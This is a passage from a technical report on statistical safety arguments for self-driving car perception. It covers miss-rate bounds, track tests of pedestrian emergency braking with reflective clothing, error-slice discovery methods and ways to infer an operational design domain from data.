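Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through this step for a very simple car. It drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear, and it brakes fully once an object seems closer than a set distance. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. Suppose that traffic statistics show fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and tests show that the car fails to react in time to fewer than one object in 1,000. Then:

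*0.01 objects per km × 0.001 misses per object = 0.00001 collisions per km*

This is one collision per 100,000 km, so the car meets the target. But each of the two limits might be wrong, and the chances of error add. If the team has 95% confidence in each limit, it has only 90% confidence in the result. Independent data for the two limits would raise this only to 90.25%. In a longer argument, five premises with 98% confidence each also guarantee only 90% together. It is hard to see how anyone could assign a confidence level to the premise that the ODD describes the road.

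Measuring how often the car meets objects separately from how often its perception fails on them requires much less driving than testing the whole car. For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, with 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that a team would need about 15,900 perception tests and 26,500 km of road observations. This assumes that both true rates are half their limits and gives each of the two parts an 80% chance of success. Testing the whole car directly would take about 2.3 million km without a collision. If the team later moves the car to a road with twice as many objects of the same kind, it can reuse the perception result and update only the rate at which the car meets objects.

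The multiplication can go wrong when conditions differ. Take an invented case in which 90% of the driving is by day and 10% at night:

| | Objects per km | Miss probability | Collisions per 100,000 km driven in that light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.005 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Night | 0.055 | 0.30% | 16.5 |

Averaged over the distance driven, the object rate is 0.01 per km and the miss probability is 0.039%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.4 collisions per 100,000 km, but the correct figure is 1.7 because more than half of the objects appear at night, when the car is most likely to miss them. The team has to multiply within each stratum before averaging, so it needs the number of objects in each stratum as well as the miss probability.

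Vaicenavicius and colleagues stress that their model is greatly simplified. It treats braking for no reason as harmless, although on a real road a following car might hit the vehicle from behind. They also expect real failures to come mainly from rare combinations of conditions. They write that brute-force testing might be the only way to prepare for these combinations if nobody understands how the system works.

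### Why a run of missed frames matters more than one

A car normally has several chances to detect an object. The pedestrian detector in the running example has a required range of 40 metres, and at 50 km/h on a wet road the vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop. The vehicle covers the 14-metre difference in about one second, or ten frames at ten frames per second. If it brakes at the first detection, one missed frame reduces its margin by 1.4 metres, and it hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses all ten frames.

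The chance of missing a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames depends almost entirely on whether the misses occur together. With a 3% miss rate in each frame and independent misses, the chance is 0.03^10, or about 6 in 10 quadrillion. If a pedestrian missed in one frame is always missed in the others, the chance is 3%. The per-frame miss rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

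Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore use the pessimistic figure to argue that a car is safe, because the chance of missing an object in every frame can't be greater than the chance of missing it in any particular frame, however the misses are related. They use the independent figure only to argue that a car is unsafe. If a car would crash too often even with independent errors, it is almost certainly unsafe, since errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

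The pessimistic bound is too weak to be useful, because no one would accept a vehicle that might hit 3% of the pedestrians in its path. It is better to count each whole approach to a pedestrian as one trial, as in the earlier sample-size calculations, and to record a failure only if the detector misses the person for too long.

### A safety case built on dangerous runs

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template for the part of a safety case that connects the detector to the vehicle. For each hazardous driving scenario, the team calculates:

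*crash risk = frequency of the scenario × chance of a dangerous run of misses × chance that the run causes a crash*

It then adds the risks from all scenarios, plus an allowance for unidentified scenarios. The allowance could be based on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% unaccounted for. This works only if automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers.

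Salay and colleagues use the example of a car with a lidar detector that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physical analysis and simulation, they found that, in the worst case, another 0.48 seconds without braking leads to a crash. At ten frames per second this is five more frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. They divided the test data, taken from KITTI, into ordinary scenes and crowded ones with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

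| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit of the miss rate (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses at that limit | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Upper limit of the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Crowded scenes are rare and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for 89% of the calculated risk because the sample is small. At the measured miss rate of 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses would be about one in ten million. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same measured miss rate, the total risk bound would fall to about a ninth of its value. A team can use this to choose which images to collect next by their effect on the risk bound, which a count of empty cells doesn't measure.

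The final bound is 2.2 crashes per ten million frames. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound allows one crash every 126 hours from this scenario alone. The true rate may be much lower, because Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection and that any 14 misses cause a crash.

Salay and colleagues also make the optimistic assumption that misses in different frames are independent. They admit that this fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 has a shape the detector never recognises. The average miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a dangerous run would be at least 0.1%, ten times the bound they calculated for all scenes together. An ODD with the attributes "clear, day, urban" would not separate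 these cars from the rest.

### How many severe errors lead to a crash?

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, 2022) proposes a simpler model, named after the mean time between failures. It multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision. An error is severe if it could lead to a crash with serious or fatal injuries.

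Their highway example covers only cars that follow another vehicle in the same lane and fail to detect it. To estimate the dangerous share of driving time, they used drone recordings of traffic on German highways. They counted a moment as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was faster and less than five seconds from hitting it. This applied 31% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% at higher speeds. The average, weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, is 19.9%, which in their model is the share of severe perception errors that become vehicle-level failures. The figure comes from human-driven traffic, and no one observed perception errors turning into crashes.

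German drivers have one severe highway accident in about 130,000 hours. To average 100,000 hours between such accidents, an automated car could make only one severe error in 20,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars, the same type of lidar detector as in Salay and colleagues' example, on 1.4 hours of recordings from another public dataset. The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The collision model counts each frame as a separate error and predicts a collision every 0.4 hours. If it counted each miss as one error, it would predict a collision about every 2.3 hours.

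Neither figure is much evidence about commercial vehicles, which combine several sensors and better software. But the nearly sixfold difference comes only from the choice of what to count. Oboril and colleagues point out that their model treats one miss of 500 frames like 100 misses of five frames each, although the single long miss is far more dangerous. They plan to include duration in later work.

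The model also assumes that perception errors are independent of dangerous situations. Heavy spray could break this assumption by both hiding the vehicle ahead and causing it to brake. In the worst case, every severe error would happen in a dangerous situation and the collision rate would be five times as high. A cautious team could leave the 19.9% out of the calculation and allow only one severe error in 100,000 hours. The percentage is also uncertain because an automated car may follow other vehicles at a different distance than human drivers do. In addition, the distribution of speeds kept changing as Oboril and colleagues added recordings, so they concluded that the dataset did not represent German highway driving well enough.

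### Replacing assumptions with bounds

Several of these calculations treat an estimated rate as exact. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* instead divides the distance from an obstacle into bins and uses the exact binomial bound described earlier to find a range for the detection probability in each bin. It then widens each range, because a detector does better at the near end of a bin than at the far end. Finally, a program finds the lowest and highest chance of a collision that fit all the ranges and the car's braking behaviour.

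The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator with a recent camera detector. They built the model from 181,000 images, then ran 500 emergency-braking tests from 50 metres at 72 km/h. The car crashed in 330 of them. The predicted range contained the true crash rate for every bin width they tried, whereas a version that used a single estimate for each bin never did.

A team has to balance two effects when choosing how wide to make the bins. Narrow bins contain few images, so their statistical ranges are wide. The ranges for wide bins have to be widened more to account for the change in distance, and the predicted range can then be too broad to be of much use.

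The method still assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the car's current state, such as its distance from the obstacle, and not on whether the detector missed the obstacle a moment earlier. The obstacle in the simulator was always the same red Toyota, so the test could not reveal a problem with unusual cars. The ranges account for having too few images, but not for misses that occur together. Of the methods described here, only the pessimistic bound of Vaicenavicius and colleagues and the counting of whole approaches make no assumptions about how misses in different frames are related.

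### What else the safety case can rest on

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why safety arguments for autonomous systems remain uncertain. They see gaps that developers must close before these systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose several additions to conventional methods, but claim only that a combination of them "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

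This caution seems right for the coverage argument, because more data reduces only some of its uncertainty. A thousand more crowded frames would shrink the largest term in Salay and colleagues' calculation, but even a million more frames of the conditions already on the list might not reduce the uncertainty about a hazard that nobody listed.

A developer can reply that coverage evidence was meant to be only part of the safety case. Herd and colleagues write that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Safety cases instead combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, including the vehicle's architecture and how its maker monitors it in operation.

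A vehicle's architecture can make a single detector's errors less dangerous. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the whole car to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters.

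Correlated failures would undo most of this saving, as with the camera and radar earlier. If the one encounter the second sensor missed was also one of the two the third sensor missed, the car failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters. BMW's framework has a separate step for analysing such dependent failures.

The developer can also change what the vehicle does. Werling and colleagues write that this usually reduces risk the most. In their simplified example, a traffic-jam system hands control back to the driver in rain and before construction sites. A narrower ODD makes the data easier to collect, but it can make the target stricter. BMW's criterion is that the system must cause less harm than human drivers, who may have fewer accidents in the easier conditions that remain.

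After release, BMW monitors whether the system and its surroundings behave as assumed in the models, and can temporarily switch the system off on certain stretches of road. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising the confidence in a safety argument while the system operates, because evidence valid at release may not stay valid.

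Monitoring works best for failures that leave a trace, such as a disagreement between the camera and the radar. If every sensor misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time to avoid a collision, the vehicle's records contain no sign of the failure. Monitoring also starts only after release, so the evidence gathered before then has to be strong enough to justify the first months of driving.

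## Do the written attributes match what makes perception fail?

The written attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) match only some of what makes perception fail. Darkness and rain make pedestrians harder to detect, but so do things few people would think to list. In one track test, two production cars slowed for a dummy in black clothing on a lit crossing, but not for the same dummy with reflective strips added. The pedestrian detector's ODD has no row for clothing, so its description of the two situations is the same.

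### A numerical domain and a written one

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that this mismatch is fundamental. Ordinary components have designed limits, like those of the camera described earlier, and a human operator understands them much as the designers do. A neural network has no such understanding of its surroundings. It processes arrays of numbers, so its actual operating domain is numerical, while the ODD that shapes its training data and tests is a human description. Ryan and McDermid conclude that relying too much on the description will create false confidence and lead engineers to miss safety problems.

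In one of their examples, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. A more serious example is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The automated vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and lost information about the person's path. Someone pushing a bicycle is well within any ODD that allows pedestrians and cyclists. Ryan and McDermid expect that a tighter written ODD, more edge cases and more training data would at best "plug a few more holes", perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

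Ryan and McDermid would still use the human-made domain to design the model. Engineers would then "interrogate" the trained model to find where it works, and write a refined description for the safety analysis. For each gap, they would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the vehicle, and retrain only if the gap were dangerous and no better remedy existed. Retraining can change where the model works, so the safety analysis might have to change as well. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is.

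A detector returns an answer for every image, and each answer is either right or wrong. Reliability is a property of a group of images, so defining a model's real domain requires someone to decide how to group them. The groups don't have to match the rows of an ODD, but a safety analyst can use them only if they correspond to something on the road. Ryan and McDermid call translating between the two a substantial challenge.

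Written attributes are also useful for reasons unrelated to how a network works. A regulator has to approve conditions that people can read. A shuttle operator can check a rain gauge before starting the morning service, but has no way to check a region in a space of six million pixel values. A data team can use weather forecasts to send cars out on rainy nights. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that developers can act on a weakness described in ODD terms, for instance by collecting more images of those conditions.

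Both sides keep the written list. They differ mainly on how much testing should follow it and how much should go toward finding attributes it leaves out. The clothing tests are a good reason to do more to find missing attributes.

### Reflective strips on a test track

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested three model year 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road. The dummy wore black clothing, black trousers with a reflective jacket, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothing. Light towers lit the crossing to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams in all 12 combinations of clothing and lighting, and high beams in one extra test with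 black clothing and no road lighting.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
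| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |
| Subaru | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | Not tested |
| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in one run, or 2%. Strips on the limbs help human drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person walking, but the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing them. Without road lighting, the Honda's failure to slow can't be attributed to the strips, because on low beams it didn't slow for any of the outfits. But at 20 lux, the Honda slowed by 39% for plain black clothing and the Mazda by 84%, and neither slowed when the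 strips were added.

More light did not always help either. The Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. The Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with black clothing at 0 and 10 lux, but worse at 20. The British illumination bands class both 10 and 20 lux as "low-ambient" light, so an ODD that uses them gives both conditions the same value, even though the Mazda's response to black clothing went from 31% to 84% between them.

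If one run is 2% of the total, each car made about 50 runs, or roughly four per combination, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The zeros for the strips are less likely to be chance, because the Mazda reacted to every other outfit at every light level.

Nobody knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd thinks they probably confounded the sensors, and the paper suggests that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle. The tests measured braking, so they can't show whether the detector missed the dummy or the software detected something but did not trigger braking. The Subaru's results show that a production car can handle the strips, so a general list of difficult conditions would not have predicted which cars failed. The dummy's strips were also on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow.

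AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes tests with real workwear: a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that meet the US "Class 3" standard. Four cars drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing at walking pace, with at least five runs for each combination of lighting (day or night) and clothing (ordinary or high-visibility). At night the cars used low beams on an unlit track. AAA had tested earlier versions of the same models at night in 2019. The table shows how many collisions the cars avoided at night when the dummy wore ordinary clothing.

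| Model | 2019 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| All | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 |

The four cars in 2025 ranged from 20% to 100%, a spread that the overall improvement reported earlier does not show. High-visibility clothing did no harm by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs with each outfit. The Accord responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing, but with high-visibility clothing it gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed all five times.

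With only five runs per condition, all three of the Accord's responses would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs 8% of the time even if clothing made no difference. The comparison with daytime is stronger evidence. The Accord avoided the same high-visibility dummy in all five daytime runs, and a split that extreme between day and night would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. Because the car responded to high-visibility clothing by day and to ordinary clothing in some of the night runs, testing the clothing only by day, or darkness only with ordinary clothing, would have missed the worst case.

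### Clustering the failures

A track test can check a suspicion about clothing, but only once someone has formed it. Error-slice discovery methods search a model's recorded mistakes for patterns that could suggest what to test. An error slice is a subset of data on which a model fails more often than elsewhere. To be useful, the examples in it must share something a person can recognise. Grouping all the missed pedestrians together gives a slice with a 100% miss rate, but it doesn't help explain why the model missed them.

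Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, find slices in three steps:

1. A model such as CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. CLIP can place phrases in the same space.
2. A statistical model sorts the images into clusters, using the embeddings, the true labels and the tested model's predictions together. Images in a cluster therefore tend to look alike and to fail in the same way.
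3. For each cluster, the program takes the average embedding, subtracts the average for the main class of object, and picks the phrase closest to what is left.

Domino was tested on 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Each setting had a model that did badly on a slice known in advance, so that the method's results could be scored. Some slices were rare in the training data, some involved a misleading correlation, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

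On photographs, the method gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings for rare slices, 41% for misleading correlations and 39% for wrong labels. In about half of the cases, the right name was among its ten best phrases out of thousands. These are good results for an automatic method, but it missed nearly two thirds of the known weaknesses, and none of the data came from driving. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

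Domino was built for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. A detector can find one pedestrian and miss another in the same picture, so a method for detectors has to examine each object and its surroundings. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds each object and a surrounding region twice as large, joins the two embeddings, and clusters the errors. In one case, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car. The larger region showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explained the mistake. Language models then describe each cluster, and an expert can correct the description or test a different idea.

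### Searching combinations of attributes

SliceLine works in the opposite order, starting from attributes. It was made for tables, so for pedestrians it needs one row per person, with columns for attributes such as clothing colour and occlusion, and for whether the detector missed the person. It searches combinations of attribute values and ranks the groups they define by error rate and size, so a large group with a moderately high error rate can outrank a tiny group with a very high one.

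Most driving datasets have no such columns. Gannamaneni and colleagues filled them in with CLIP in their 2025 work, which also contains the correction formula for label errors described earlier. They cropped each pedestrian from the image and used CLIP to assign values for attributes such as age, clothing colour and blur. They then corrected the error rates for CLIP's mistakes and ran SliceLine on single attributes and pairs of attributes.

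On BDD100K, one of the five top-ranked slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. On Cityscapes, with a different model, a slice with 9% of the pedestrians had an error rate of 10.5%, seven times the average. Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour recurred in the slice descriptions. But some of these labels were poor. CLIP recognised only 30% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in BDD100K and 23% of those in Cityscapes, so any slice based on clothing colour depends heavily on the correction.

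They also compared their method with Domino on the celebrity photographs described earlier, using the human labels to find the true weak slices. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the model's errors, which is probably too broad to be useful, and it overlapped little with any of the five worst true slices. But unlike SliceLine, Domino can find a weakness that no one has listed. With a column for clothing colour, SliceLine might find that the detector misses people in dark coats, but it would find the problem with reflective strips only if someone had added a column for them.

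### Letting a language model propose the conditions

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to write the attributes by comparing pairs of images from the dataset and answering questions about what makes the task hard. The attributes cover the object, the background and the whole image, such as "background clutter: high". The language model then tags every image, and a program goes through the combinations of tags, dropping any with fewer than ten examples and any on which the tested model does better than on a broader group that contains it.

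The program searched combinations of three attributes for cars and pedestrians in KITTI. It counted a combination as an error slice if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 0.2 lower than average. It found 4,808 error slices for the weakest of four detectors and 2,014 for the strongest. The detectors' lists of their worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average. Chen and colleagues think these failures come from the difficulty of the task itself. Such attribute combinations are good candidates for a written ODD because they are likely to remain difficult when the developer changes the model.

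They also predicted weak slices that the dataset had not revealed. When they replaced one tag in a known error slice with a similar tag, a KITTI detector did 65% worse than average on the new slices. The detector did 18% worse than average on slices that the language model proposed from general knowledge.

Separate tags are bad at describing failures that depend on how things relate to each other. The tags "bicycle" and "hidden" don't specify that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes each suspected weakness as a sentence, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". One language model proposes sentences from general knowledge, and other language models propose them from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the sentence. If the sentence describes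 a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. The program orders the objects by score, measures this trend within short runs of them, and keeps the sentence if the steepest trend exceeds a threshold.

This rule seems lenient, because one miss at the top of a narrow range of scores can produce a steep trend. But a stricter version that required a statistically significant correlation did about as well. The program dropped "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, although distance is one of the first attributes an engineer would list. It had too few examples to decide about cars largely hidden by trees.

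Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 types of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each type belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD described its slices in 102 sentences, and another language model judged that 74% of them matched a real failure type, compared with 36% of the 3,666 tag combinations that HiBug2 used. Real use would be harder, because Zhang and colleagues removed all errors outside the 21 types, which could otherwise have misled the search.

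All these methods can find only what is in the images. If a dataset has no images of people wearing reflective strips at night, clustering cannot group them. A language model might still suggest the strips as a cause of failure, but the team would have no data to test the idea.

### Do people understand the slices?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices lead people to the right conclusion. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 slices of up to 20 photographs, in which a model had often failed to recognise an object such as a train or a giraffe, and described where the model seemed to do badly. The slices came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of the model's errors. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted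 each description and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general.

They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions that people drew from its slices were wrong. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were no more likely to be right (60%) than descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices overall (61%). The three people who saw each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from these two methods.

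Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms mislead people because they are designed to collect errors. A slice might show 15 giraffes behind trees, most of which the model missed, even though it detects nearly all the other giraffes behind trees in the dataset. The viewer sees a clear pattern and cannot tell that the images are a biased sample. A driving team misled in this way could spend months collecting images of a condition the model already handles well.

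### Why a handful of errors proves little

A search through thousands of small slices will find some with high miss rates even if the model has no special weakness. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses exactly 3% of pedestrians in every condition, and a program examines 5,000 slices of ten pedestrians each. The chance that a slice has two or more misses is about 3.5%, so about 170 slices will have a miss rate of at least 20%. Several will probably have a plausible description, such as "woman with a pushchair near a bus stop".

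One such slice, with two misses among ten pedestrians, is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%. Even this range is biased upward, because the program picked the slice for its misses. The remedy is to keep the description unchanged and test it on pedestrians not used in the search. If the true miss rate is 20%, 60 new pedestrians should produce about 12 misses. If it is 3%, the chance of six or more misses is about 1%. A team that tests dozens of slices still has to correct for the number of tests, as with the strata earlier.

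### Finding the cause

A slice can pass this test on new data and still have the wrong description. Suppose the detector misses 12% of pedestrians with umbrellas and 3% of those without. People mostly carry umbrellas in the rain, so the engineer matches pedestrians who have umbrellas with pedestrians who don't in the same rain, as in the earlier day-and-night comparison. If the detector misses 11% of the matched pedestrians without umbrellas, umbrellas explain only one percentage point of the nine-point difference. "Umbrella" would still predict misses, but collecting more pictures of umbrellas in dry weather would do little to reduce them.

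Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, turned this comparison into a standard check for suspected slices. They used 24,424 records of pedestrians from the CARLA simulator, which draws each person from a stock of digital figures. A model that marks the pixels belonging to each object did worse on some figures than on others. They matched pedestrians in two groups by distance, visible share of the body, and size and position in the image, then averaged the performance gap over the pairs that were similar enough. If this average is much smaller than the original gap, something other than the figure is probably responsible, and the unmatched pedestrians are a good place to look for it. The figure was the cause in only some cases.

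Matching can adjust only for what someone has recorded. The simulator supplied the distance and visibility of every pedestrian, but the comparison did not include the contrast between a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it. On real images, many of the recorded values would also come from models, which make mistakes.

A track test avoids both problems. AAA kept the car, track, headlights, speed and dummy's path the same, within set tolerances, and changed only the clothing, so a result like the Accord's can't be due to where road workers usually stand. Kidd and Spivey varied lighting as well as clothing, which is necessary because the effect of one can depend on the other.

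Even a controlled experiment may not identify which property matters if several change at once, as they did in AAA's test, where the outfit differed from the ordinary one in colour, fluorescence and reflective material. To find out whether moving reflections interfere with detection by the Honda and the Mazda, a tester could compare strips on the arms and legs with strips of the same area on the chest, and a walking dummy with one that glides without moving its limbs. Where a track test is too expensive, a team can change one property in a simulator or by editing a real picture, though this raises the same doubts about realism as artificial fog.

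### Writing the cause back into the ODD

Once a team has confirmed a cause of failure, it can add an attribute to the ODD, give it measurable values, label the existing data with it, and set a minimum number of test cases. For the pedestrian detector, the new attribute might be "reflective clothing", with the values "none", "jacket or vest" and "strips on the limbs". If the detector meets its miss-rate limit for all three, the team has evidence for keeping the attribute in the ODD as a permitted condition.

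Excluding a condition works only if the vehicle or its operator can recognise it in time to respond. Reflective strips on clothing fail this test. No operator can know before a journey what a pedestrian will be wearing, and the vehicle would have to notice the strips using the same camera that feeds the detector that fails on them. The sentence "the system does not operate near people in reflective strips" would therefore be accurate but useless. What the team can write depends on what can recognise the cause of the failure, as in these examples.

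| Confirmed cause | What could recognise it in time | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | A clock, the vehicle's position and its heading | Exclude certain sun angles from the ODD |
| Reflective strips on road workers | Notices and maps of roadworks, for planned sites only | Exclude mapped roadworks at night, and improve detection for everyone else |
| Dark coat against a dark hedge | A thermal camera or lidar, if the vehicle has one | Add the sensor, or drive more slowly on unlit roads |
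| A cluster of failures that nobody can describe | Perhaps software that compares new images with the cluster | Keep the images as a test set, and leave the ODD's text unchanged |

Excluding mapped roadworks from the ODD would not protect a driver who has stopped to change a tyre and put on a reflective jacket. Here the team has to fix the perception system, add a sensor that works differently, or narrow the ODD by an attribute that someone can check, such as night driving on unlit roads. High beams might also help. They helped both the Honda and the Mazda with black clothing, but Kidd and Spivey did not test them with the reflective strips.

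Software that recognises a cluster on board also needs a rule for how long the vehicle may be outside its real domain before it has to react, which Ryan and McDermid leave open. A vehicle that handed over control after every missed frame would be unusable. The team would also have to rebuild this software after each retraining, because the new model may fail on different images.

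## Can an ODD be inferred from where a model performs reliably?

Engineers can use test results to find the conditions in which a model seems reliable and propose those conditions as its ODD. They then need new test data to confirm the proposal, because a model can do well in some conditions by chance. They also usually have to simplify the ODD's boundary before operators can follow it.

A different method draws the boundary around the conditions for which data exist. The two methods can produce opposite results, though they are easy to confuse because both start from recordings instead of a written list. The figures below are invented, and the limit in the last column is a 3% miss rate.

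| Condition | Training images | Miss rate in tests | In a domain drawn around the data | In a domain drawn around success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 200,000 | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate rain, night | 20,000 | 15% | Yes | No |
| Light fog, day | None | 2% | No | Yes |
| Snowfall, night | None | 40% | No | No |

Whether it makes sense to infer an ODD depends on the definition. In SAE's definition, the ODD is a design decision. Weyns and Andersson (2023) argue in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* that all software has an ODD, whether or not anyone has written it down, and that a neural network's ODD may be hard to determine in advance. Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, include in the ODD every domain where people can use the system safely, whether its makers established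 this by design or by testing. On these two views, an engineer who infers an ODD is measuring something that already exists.

### A boundary around the data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center for the first kind of domain. Each record in its data is a list of numerical measurements of conditions, such as altitude and speed, rather than camera pixels. For the pedestrian detector, the measurements could be rain rate, light level and the vehicle's speed.

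Engineers first separate the records that belong in the domain from those that do not, and set some of the first group aside for later. They merge near-duplicates, so that a car waiting at a red light doesn't supply hundreds of copies of the same evidence. The remaining records become anchor points. Each anchor gives the conditions around it an affinity, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

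*αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × (distance from x to anchor i / width of anchor i)²)*

The program sets the widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors. Where there are many records, the widths are large enough to bridge the gaps between them. An isolated anchor gets a narrower width, so one odd recording adds little to the domain. The program then combines the affinities of all *N* anchors:

*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))*

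Suppose there are only two anchors, at 2 and 4 mm of rain per hour, each with a width of 1 mm/h. At 3 mm/h, each has an affinity of 0.61, and their combined affinity is 0.85. At 6 mm/h, the combined affinity is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 3 mm/h and excludes 6 mm/h.

Next, the program checks that each excluded point, a record known to lie outside the domain, has an affinity below a fixed ceiling. If a point's affinity is too high, the program narrows the width of the anchor that contributes most to it and checks again, repeating until every excluded point is below the ceiling. In tests on artificial domains, this made the method reject at most 5% of the valid points it had previously accepted.

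The last step sets the actual threshold, using the records set aside earlier. An engineer decides how often the domain may wrongly exclude a condition like those recorded, say 10% of the time. With 999 held-out records, the threshold is the 100th lowest affinity among them, so a new record from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. The threshold must also be higher than the ceiling to keep every excluded point outside the domain.

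### The aircraft test

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The ODDs of both parts were already known, so the results could be compared with them. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical part, 385,925 for the horizontal part, and a million test points for each.

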